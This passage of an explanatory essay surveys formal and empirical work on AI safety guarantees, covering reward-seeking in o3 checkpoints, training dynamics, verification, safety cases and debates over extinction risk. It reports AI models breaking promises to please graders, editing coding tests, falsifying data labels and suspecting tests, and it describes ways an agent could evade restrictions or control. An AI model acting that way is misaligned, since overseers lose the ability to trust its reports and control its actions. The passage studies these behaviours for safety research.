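The quantilizer requires the fewest assumptions about the world, since its bound holds whether or not anyone understands why an action is harmful. It is also the easiest to approximate by sampling, although a contributor to a Forethought discussion in 2026 called training one an open problem. The pessimistic designs can improve on people by a larger margin, but they require the true hypothesis to be on a list that a computer can search. Scientist AI is the most ambitious of the five and the hardest to assess, because its main assumption is about how training behaves.

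Developers may not accept these losses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, since it restricts their planning everywhere and not only where the objective is wrong. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent's training rewards extend and using people's approval in place of later results. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented language-model agents from learning to game their rewards over several steps. This method sacrifices less performance, but the experiments do not bound the harm such an agent might do elsewhere.

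## What separates the proofs from trained models and deployed software

The guarantee for Scientist AI depends on which Predictors training is likely to produce, and nobody has measured that. Most of the other theorems have a similar gap. They are about agents that maximise a known objective, but training a neural network produces billions of numbers, none labelled as a goal. If the network has goals, people have to infer them from its behaviour or from the little they understand of its internals.

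Some researchers have tried to close this gap by measuring how closely trained models resemble the agents in the theorems, and others by trying to prove results about real networks and software.

### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. After training, the model might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which by watching the model.

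*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model, asked directly, chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

Describing the grader's taste alone had proved ambiguous, since a helpful model might conclude that users share it. Researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy of each model on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies behave differently, and each leans towards what it thinks the grader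 likes, the model is sensitive to the grader.

The main subjects were four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its coding task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

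| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar pattern, as did tests of neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. For the style tests, the researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint and compared them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader grew over training, while the gaps between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

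The style gaps were measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. In the same unit, the promise-breaking gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had taught them to pass coding tests by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

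The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty, so the differences between copies are more informative than the rates themselves. Because the researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret.

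Even so, this is some of the best evidence on whether the theorems apply to trained models. The late checkpoint resembles the agents in the theorems about misspecified objectives, because it often pursues a score at the expense of what its developers want. It is less clear that it resembles the agents that resist shutdown, because those agents act to gain reward at later steps. A model that pursues only a good grade on its present task gains nothing by avoiding shutdown afterwards, which would be consistent with the models that accepted shutdown once they had submitted their answers. Short tasks can't show how much later rewards affect a model's choices, so they provide no estimate of the discount factor, on which the result of the first off-switch example depended.

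### Which traits training spreads

If reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to its grader, it would be useful to know when this happens in general. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. It lets people compare measurements rather than rely only on qualitative arguments. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

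A simple calculation illustrates why variety could matter. Suppose a network can handle each kind of task either by a habit specific to that kind or by a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each training step uses one task and multiplies the weight of every strategy that works on it by 1.02. Training lasts 1,000 steps, and the general strategy starts with a millionth of the weight of each habit.

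| Kinds of task | Steps that strengthen each habit | Steps that strengthen the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy relative to a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 to 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 55 to 1 |

This favors the general strategy too much, because a network is seldom reinforced for behavior it almost never produces. But *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, also found in a toy model that enough variety can make reward-seeking win from a very low starting probability. Lower starting probabilities required more variety, and the boundary was a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

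"Do what the user wants" is also a general strategy. If it works on all 1,000 steps, variety helps it and reward-seeking equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The ratio changes only when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards something nobody wanted on 50 steps, reward-seeking gains on the other strategy by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. In this simple picture, developers who want varied training have a strong reason to fix their graders first.

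Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, and scores improved on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. This is encouraging, but benchmarks have graders too, and the models might have improved only by getting better at guessing what graders like. The test with invented documents could help distinguish that from a real spread of good traits.

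Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents' goals carried over, which is evidence against the assumption, at least for agents like these. The study doesn't show whether accepting shutdown would be a salient feature to a large model.

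### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Developers might not need to know what a network wants if they can prove that the system around it prevents harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches based on this idea. Each has a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. (The cautious estimates of harm in the previous section are bounds of this kind.)

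Suppose a neural network controls the heater of a chemical tank that becomes dangerous above 90 degrees.

| Component | In the tank |
|---|---|
| World model | With the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute; with the heater off, it never rises |
| Specification | The temperature never exceeds 90 degrees |
| Verifier | A proof about a gate that lets the network turn on the heater for the next minute only if the tank is at 87 degrees or below |

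The proof takes two lines. If the tank is at 87 degrees or below, a minute of heating brings it to 90 at most. Above 87, the heater is off and the temperature can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 90 therefore never exceeds 90, whatever the network has learned and whatever its goals.

This world model is deliberately very crude. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a model that covers every effect relevant to the specification, if necessary by overestimating what could happen, but not a complete model of the world. Undecidability doesn't prevent the proof either, because the proof concerns one particular gate. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, warned that press reports made the theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues sound like a refutation of formal verification.

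Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a much bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that a machine much smarter than people might get past any safeguard that merely seems to work, but that no machine, however intelligent, can do something mathematically impossible. They also rely on proofs being far easier to check than to find. People could ask an AI they don't trust to write a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and run the program only if a small, simple checker accepts the proof.

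Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify. Special hardware would then run code only if it came with a valid proof.

The proof rules out violations only *within the world model*, though. If the network also controls a steam valve that the model leaves out, it can overheat the tank without contradicting the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that an agent can't do what is mathematically impossible, but a smarter agent is more likely to find such a valve.

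### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed practical limits that engineers have understood for decades. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what an AI will do in the world. Dickson argues that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about initial conditions, the state of things when the proof begins to apply. In the tank, a thermometer that reads 4 degrees low is enough to cause a failure, because the gate receives a reading of 87 degrees when the real temperature is 91 and turns on the heater.

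Biology is probably the worst case. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that modelling it well enough would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a faithful model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

Advocates can reply that a cautious world model doesn't need these details, which is true for the tank because all the heat comes through one heater, so a generous upper limit on the heater covers every case. The reply is much weaker for an AI that designs drugs. A model that allows for everything an unfamiliar molecule might do in the body has to allow for serious harm, and a verifier using it could approve almost nothing. An AI that talks to people has the same problem, because nobody has a useful upper limit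 on what a conversation can lead to.

Another reply is that engineers' rare use of formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because they have not yet had to defend against adversaries as capable as future AI, and they have not had AI to do the mathematics. This is a good answer to the objection that proofs will always take too much work. But Dickson's main objection is that rules and measurements are missing, and a better prover would not supply them.

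Proof methods have limits even in chip design, where the rules are known and manufacturers have invested heavily in proof. Designers prove individual arithmetic units correct but rely on simulation for larger parts of a chip. In a case published in 2023, a proof about double-precision division took 7.5 hours to run after the engineers had split the problem into easier pieces.

### ARIA changes course

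The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote the original thesis, which came out in early 2024. According to Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aimed to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains. One part of the programme would build shared mathematical tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and another would train AI systems to use them.

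In November 2025 the agency stopped the second phase of the machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team, and that the programme would probably have chosen no applicants. The agency put more effort into the mathematical tools instead.

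Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and ARIA announced in its *Safeguarded AI* update that the programme would shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also accepting proposals for a small number of further projects, which it reviews in quarterly batches.

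The agency attributed the change to progress in AI, not to Dickson's objections, but the programme has moved to the area where those objections are weakest. Software runs on processors whose makers have documented how they behave, so most of the world model already exists.

A processor's official specification does not fully describe its behavior. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let programs read memory they had no permission to read. The attacks exploited the way processors guess which instructions will come next, and recovered the data by measuring how long later operations took. A proof that relied on the official specification would have missed these flaws, because the specification covers what each instruction computes but very little about timing.

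### Proofs about trained networks

Proving something about a neural network doesn't require running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues found shorter proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They studied 151 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

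With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check one by one. But a proof can take less work because these networks simply pay most attention to the largest number in the list and copy whatever they attend to. To prove that the network answers 40 when 40 is the largest number, it is enough to show that the smaller numbers can't outweigh it, even in the worst case. Checking worst cases like this takes work roughly proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴, and gives a guaranteed minimum for how often the network is right.

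Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and they generally guaranteed less. Much of the difficulty comes from noise, the many small leftovers with no apparent pattern that remain after the simple method has explained most of what the network does. A proof has to cover the case where they all shift the result in the wrong direction. If there are 100 leftovers of size 0.1 with random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but the proof must allow for 10. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the proof guarantees nothing.

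In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later studied a harder task at a similar scale, using one-hidden-layer networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

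Much larger networks do allow proofs, but of narrower properties. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified that an image classifier's answer would not change if someone altered the picture slightly. They add random noise to the picture many times and take the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than

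σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 0.64. Since p has to be estimated by sampling, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

The method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it scales well. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier was certifiably right on 49% of test pictures for any change smaller than 0.5. This guarantee applies to a network with millions of weights, but it is very modest. A standard ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

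Both kinds of proof depend on a specification that nobody disputes, such as "the largest number in the list" or "the same answer as before". A proof that a language model will honour a request to stop would need to define what counts as honouring the request for everything the model might write or do.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work of finding proofs was reason enough to use formal verification sparingly. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C code, and the whole effort, including tools, took some 20 person-years.

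AI has changed this very quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher. The following month Axiom Math published the first such proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

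These results strongly support the part of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that once looked most optimistic. Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the proofs, because a checker goes through every step. Having agents write proofs and a checker test them could make it practical to verify far more software than before.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is the one they wanted. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups takes more care because its statement lists several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, each of which needs a correct definition. Mathematicians had long agreed on those definitions, but there is no agreed definition of "the AI does not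 undermine human control".

Mistakes in specifications are easy to make, even for small programs. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI that has to produce a valid proof might well find that program. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The specification for the tank has a similar hole, because a gate that never allows heating satisfies it.

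Fast automated proof can help with this too. Before relying on a specification, engineers can list outcomes they want to avoid and use a prover to check whether the specification rules them out. For the sorting program, they might check whether the specification allows items to disappear, and learn within seconds that it does. They can then fix it and check again. This finds only the problems that somebody thinks to check for, though AI can suggest more of them. It helps even less with the world model, which somebody has to check by inspecting the tank itself.

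Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that helps to produce verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He thinks that restricting developers to verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Verified software would still make general AI systems easier to contain, since an agent usually needs a flaw in the software to break out of a sandbox.

### Arguing from proof and evidence together

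Developers need a way to combine a proof with the evidence for its premises. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and backs each with a proof, a test or other evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers could make about advanced AI: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

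A proof fits into a safety case quite neatly. It shows that the main claim can fail only if at least one of its premises fails, so the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise fails. For the tank, the engineers might estimate these for a year of operation:

| Premise | Evidence | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute | Measurements at full power | 0.1% |
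| Nothing else heats the tank | Inspection of the pipes | 1% |
| The thermometer is accurate | Regular calibration | 0.5% |
| The gate runs as the proof assumes | Verified code, tested hardware | 0.1% |

The chance of overheating is then at most 1.7%, whether or not the failures are independent. A perfect gate would lower this limit only to 1.6%, while a second inspection of the pipes might cut it by half.

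For a frontier model, some of these entries are very hard to fill in. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo Research had only three days and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The 0.17% figure would therefore give very little support to a safety case that relied on the model being trustworthy.

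An argument from control measures relies less on the model's motives, and more of its premises concern software that people can verify. However, it can underestimate the risk of deliberate failures. The engineers' estimates for the tank come from how often thermometers and pipes fail by accident. A capable agent that wanted to overheat the tank would look for the easiest premise to break, and a thermometer that fails by chance once in 200 years might fail in the first week if the agent learned how to fool it.

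## Claims that neither proof nor experiment can yet test

The engineers in the tank example could estimate how often a thermometer fails because many thermometers have failed before. Nobody can estimate in the same way how likely a superintelligence is to escape human control or kill everyone. People still make confident claims about both, and many of these claims cannot yet be tested by proof or experiment. The reasons vary from claim to claim, so a method that makes one claim testable may not help with another.

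### Four obstacles to a test

Some claims can't be tested because their terms have no agreed meaning. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other mental state. There is no agreed test for self-awareness in a machine, so if someone claims that AI will escape human control once it becomes self-aware, two people could watch the same system for years and still disagree about whether the claim had come true.

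A claim can also cover too many systems to test. No number of failed designs would confirm that nobody will ever build a controllable superintelligence. One controllable superintelligence would refute the claim, but tests couldn't show that a machine will never escape control, since one that has stayed under control for a century might still escape later. A proof could settle a claim of this kind, as Turing did when he proved that no program can determine whether every program halts.

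Other claims could be confirmed only when it is too late to act on the result. For example, if a superintelligence trained by today's methods would kill everyone, nobody would survive the experiment that confirmed it.

The remaining obstacle is that an adequate model may be too complex to analyse. One example is the claim that leaving most economic decisions to AI would make the average person poorer within 50 years. Its terms are fairly clear, but a model would have to include firms, governments, voters and many AI systems, all reacting to one another, and nobody could prove much about such a model.

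These obstacles need not be permanent. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves round the Sun, but nobody measured such a shift reliably until 1838, almost 300 years after he published. Until then, the prediction was untestable only because instruments weren't good enough. A claim is untestable *in principle* if no possible observation would favour it over some rival. Claims about the tea drinker's preferences are untestable in principle if behaviour is the only evidence allowed, because opposite preferences can produce exactly the same choices.

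"Undecidable" has a different meaning and applies only to a family of questions, such as whether each possible program halts. Whether one particular superintelligence would kill everyone is a single question, so it can't be undecidable in this sense. People who call it undecidable usually mean that nobody knows the answer.

### Goodhart's law taken to extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson give the fullest treatment of the complexity problem in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). They define "extinction-level Goodhart's law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would wipe out humanity. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain to be informative about the usual argument for it.

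The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only what happens in the limit of extreme optimisation. Someone could accept it and still expect that no AI will ever cause extinction, because they believe no real system will optimise that hard.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. They agree to test this with a model. To evaluate Bob's argument, the model only needs to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. It doesn't need to be fully realistic, which might require differential calculus that perhaps nobody in their world has invented. A model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument, however precise it is in other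 ways.

A model can also fail less obviously, for example by leaving out the size of the Moon. The Moon moves at about 1 km per second and has a radius of about 1,740 km. If we ignore gravity, a rocket aimed at where the Moon's centre is at launch would still hit the Moon if the flight took up to about 29 minutes, but would miss if it took three days. Without the radius, Alice and Bob couldn't work out how fast the rocket needs to be.

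The same method gives one condition for each step of the argument about extinction.

| Step in the argument | What a model must include | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify their values, because ideas such as "happiness" are hard to define in terms of physics | The things people care about are not basic elements of the environment | An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
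| A misspecified goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
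| Restrictions fail against a powerful agent, because the world offers many ways round them | At least one such way exists | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues consider four ways around a restriction, using the example of a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, rub out the chalk, or use a trick its designers never imagined. The corresponding features of a model are, in the same order, other agents that respond flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions inside the environment, and dynamics unknown to the designer.

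The fifth condition, which applies to any subject, is that the modeller must at least have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a good model of the game itself but a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms.

Kovarik and colleagues also describe a property that a model needs for rigorous theory, though not for experiments. The property is that, for each goal, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a nearly optimal strategy and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker have this property, but the real world and a simulation of it that runs on Newtonian physics do not.

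Each of the five conditions seems to make a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to prove much about. Experiments are the alternative, but they may require building more and more powerful AI, and so running the risk in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, whether or not it is real, might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

### Are the conditions necessary?

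Kovarik and colleagues claim only that these conditions are necessary for evaluating one argument. The hypothesis could be settled in some other way. For example, if Alice's rocket doesn't have enough fuel to leave the atmosphere, a model with a stationary Moon is enough to show that it will miss.

It is less clear that the conditions make a model unmanageable. Suppose an agent wants a row of ten cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, to match a target, and can change one cell at a time. The first cell acts as a lock. The agent can always change it, but can't change any other cell while it is 0. A "person" is any three neighbouring cells that read 1-0-1. This row meets all four conditions in the table, because people are patterns instead of basic elements, the agent can take anything apart, some arrangements contain nobody, and the lock is within the agent's reach. The problem is still trivial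 to solve, since the agent can set the first cell to 1, arrange the other cells, and then set the first cell to its target value.

Of the 1,024 possible targets, 351 contain no person, so about a third of goals lead to extinction, and the hypothesis is false in this version of the model. If a person is instead defined as one particular pattern of eight cells, at most 12 targets contain a person, so nearly 99% of goals lead to extinction, and the hypothesis is roughly true.

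This gives us no reason to worry more or less about AI, because nobody designed the row to resemble the world. But that means the complexity comes mainly from the demand for accuracy. Kovarik and colleagues ask only for an attempt to be at least somewhat accurate, and they don't specify how much accuracy is enough. Whether theorists can detect the risk depends heavily on that threshold.

Researchers can also study the steps separately. Because the argument needs every step, a model of one step can undermine it without representing the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes has no outcome that stands for extinction, but it helps show when a misspecified objective is ruinous and when it is harmless. Kovarik and colleagues accept that separate sub-problems might be manageable. This approach could easily miss a danger that arises only when the steps interact, but it suggests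 that "invisible" is too strong a word. Climate scientists can similarly check parts of the theory of nuclear winter against volcanic eruptions and large forest fires, even though nobody can test the theory by starting a nuclear war.

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader thought literal extinction an odd outcome to study, because it depends on very speculative matters, such as whether aliens would pay an AI to preserve human minds. The reader suggested studying outcomes in which AI probably kills more than a billion people instead. Kovarik replied that the ideas do not depend on which outcome one chooses. Another reader argued that the paper's list of conditions was incomplete, because an AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them alive if another AI offered it resources to do so. A model of literal extinction would then have to include such bargaining. This objection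 seems correct, and it makes the modelling harder, though Kovarik and colleagues never claimed that their conditions were sufficient.

Kovarik also suggested that computer scientists would probably not have found evidence for the hypothesis with their usual methods even if it were true. By the same reasoning, they would probably not have found evidence against it. The lack of a formal demonstration is therefore weak evidence either way.

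### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, blame the people making the argument. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They summarise it as arguing that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have alien preferences and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

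Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory of how training works should also make predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand evidence from a superintelligence, since none exists yet. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to predict that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and then saying that their theory had been compatible with this all along. They compare the suggestion that a friendly model may be hiding other goals to the suspicion that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. They say this is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

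Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge in early 2024 in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a salesman points out that every past investor who withdrew from a certain fund got back 144% of their money after two years. He says that expecting the same return next time is pure observation, while suspecting fraud is mere theory. Yudkowsky replies that both predictions need a theory that connects the past to the future. He adds that being easy to falsify does not make a claim likely. A single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, yet most coins are fair.

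The cookies and the investment fund are persuasive analogies because we know roughly how common poisoners and swindlers are, and what they tend to do first. We have no such record for AI systems more powerful than people, so each analogy takes its starting probability from human life. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a forum response to the dispute, says that much of a person's estimate depends on their prior beliefs and how heavily they weigh theory against observation. Its author also thinks that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable, but denies that this makes them wrong.

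S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. If so, the lack of such attempts is weak evidence that models don't want to. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument for a future risk doesn't need a demonstration today. This is a fair point, but any premises about what training produces are empirical.

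Probability theory also requires that if an incident would support either side's theory, its absence counts against that theory. Suppose one theory gives a 30% chance that next year's audits will catch a model in serious scheming, and its rival gives 10%. If the audits catch one, the odds in favour of the first theory triple. If they don't, those odds fall by about a fifth. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of incident as support, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. They should therefore count the absence of such incidents against their theory, if only slightly.

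Barnett and colleagues dismiss all six as human rather than alien behaviour. S.K. counters with GPT-4o's apparent obsession with spirals. Incidents like these can't settle the question until someone says in advance which behaviour would count as alien.

The forum question *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* makes a different complaint, that the case consists of many alternative routes to disaster, so closing one only leads to another. This is a problem only if people keep adding routes. If the list is fixed, each refuted route counts against the conclusion. For example, if there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the total risk is 41%, and closing one route lowers it to 34%.

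### Is optimism about iteration any easier to test?

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe in the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems they find. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, are hard to switch off but can't take over the world. They argue that people will be able to see and correct problems during that period.

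This view has testable implications, namely that failures appear in mild forms before they become dangerous and that methods that fix one generation of AI mostly work on the next. But the claim that iteration will keep working even when AI could overpower everyone can't be fully tested until that point. A catastrophe would falsify it, which makes it more falsifiable than the claim that a catastrophe will happen some day, but neither can be settled beforehand.

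*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* discusses the point at which AI systems could first disempower everyone if they tried. People can learn from lesser failures before then, for instance by catching systems that attempt a takeover and fail. The essay also notes that people sometimes get complex things right on the first try, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one.

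*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives a less encouraging example from space. Engineers could update the Viking 1 lander's software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so nobody could send a correction. This shows how a plan to fix mistakes later can fail if a mistake disables the means of fixing them. It is a risk and not a general rule, since NASA has repaired other probes by radio, including Voyager 1 in 2024.

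The disagreement therefore depends largely on how closely systems that couldn't overpower people resemble systems that could. Developers can check whether safety methods carry over from one generation to the next, although the results are hard to interpret when models often suspect they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did. Developers can't check whether the methods carry over at the last step, to systems that could overpower people.

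### A claim still waiting for its theorem

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has organised research projects on Landry's ideas, make a stronger claim than Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is uncontainable, meaning that no control system could be complete enough to keep it safe in the long run. While recruiting a team to write a proof, Ellen acknowledged that nobody had yet proved this mathematically from empirically sound premises.

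The argument starts from the fact that machines need different conditions from people. Factories that make computer chips use extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and machines last better with little oxygen or water. If machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, some variants will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply, and those variants will spread. Over time, these changes will make the Earth better for machines and uninhabitable for people, even if no machine wants or plans this. Landry and Ellen argue that no built-in control system could track and correct all these effects.

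Anders Sandberg, a researcher advising the project, proposed a simple model for the part about control. It represents the AGI and its control system as functions that turn strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness" (how thoroughly they mix information). The hope is to prove limits on how well one function can keep another's outputs acceptable.

Landry and Ellen would have to prove that control systems always remove harmful variants at less than the rate needed to stop them from spreading. Proving that control is always incomplete would not be enough. Suppose a harmful variant multiplies 2% faster than the others in each generation, and a control system removes only 2% of its copies each time. The variant's share changes by a factor of 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996 per generation, so it slowly dies out. The existence of selection does not by itself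 establish how the two rates compare.

The word "eventually" causes a similar problem. If control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, failure is almost certain in the end, with a 63% chance within 10,000 years. But if the annual risk halves every century, the total risk is only about 2%, however long the machines last. Whether failure is almost certain depends on how quickly control improves. Without a deadline, no period of safe coexistence could refute the claim that control will eventually fail.

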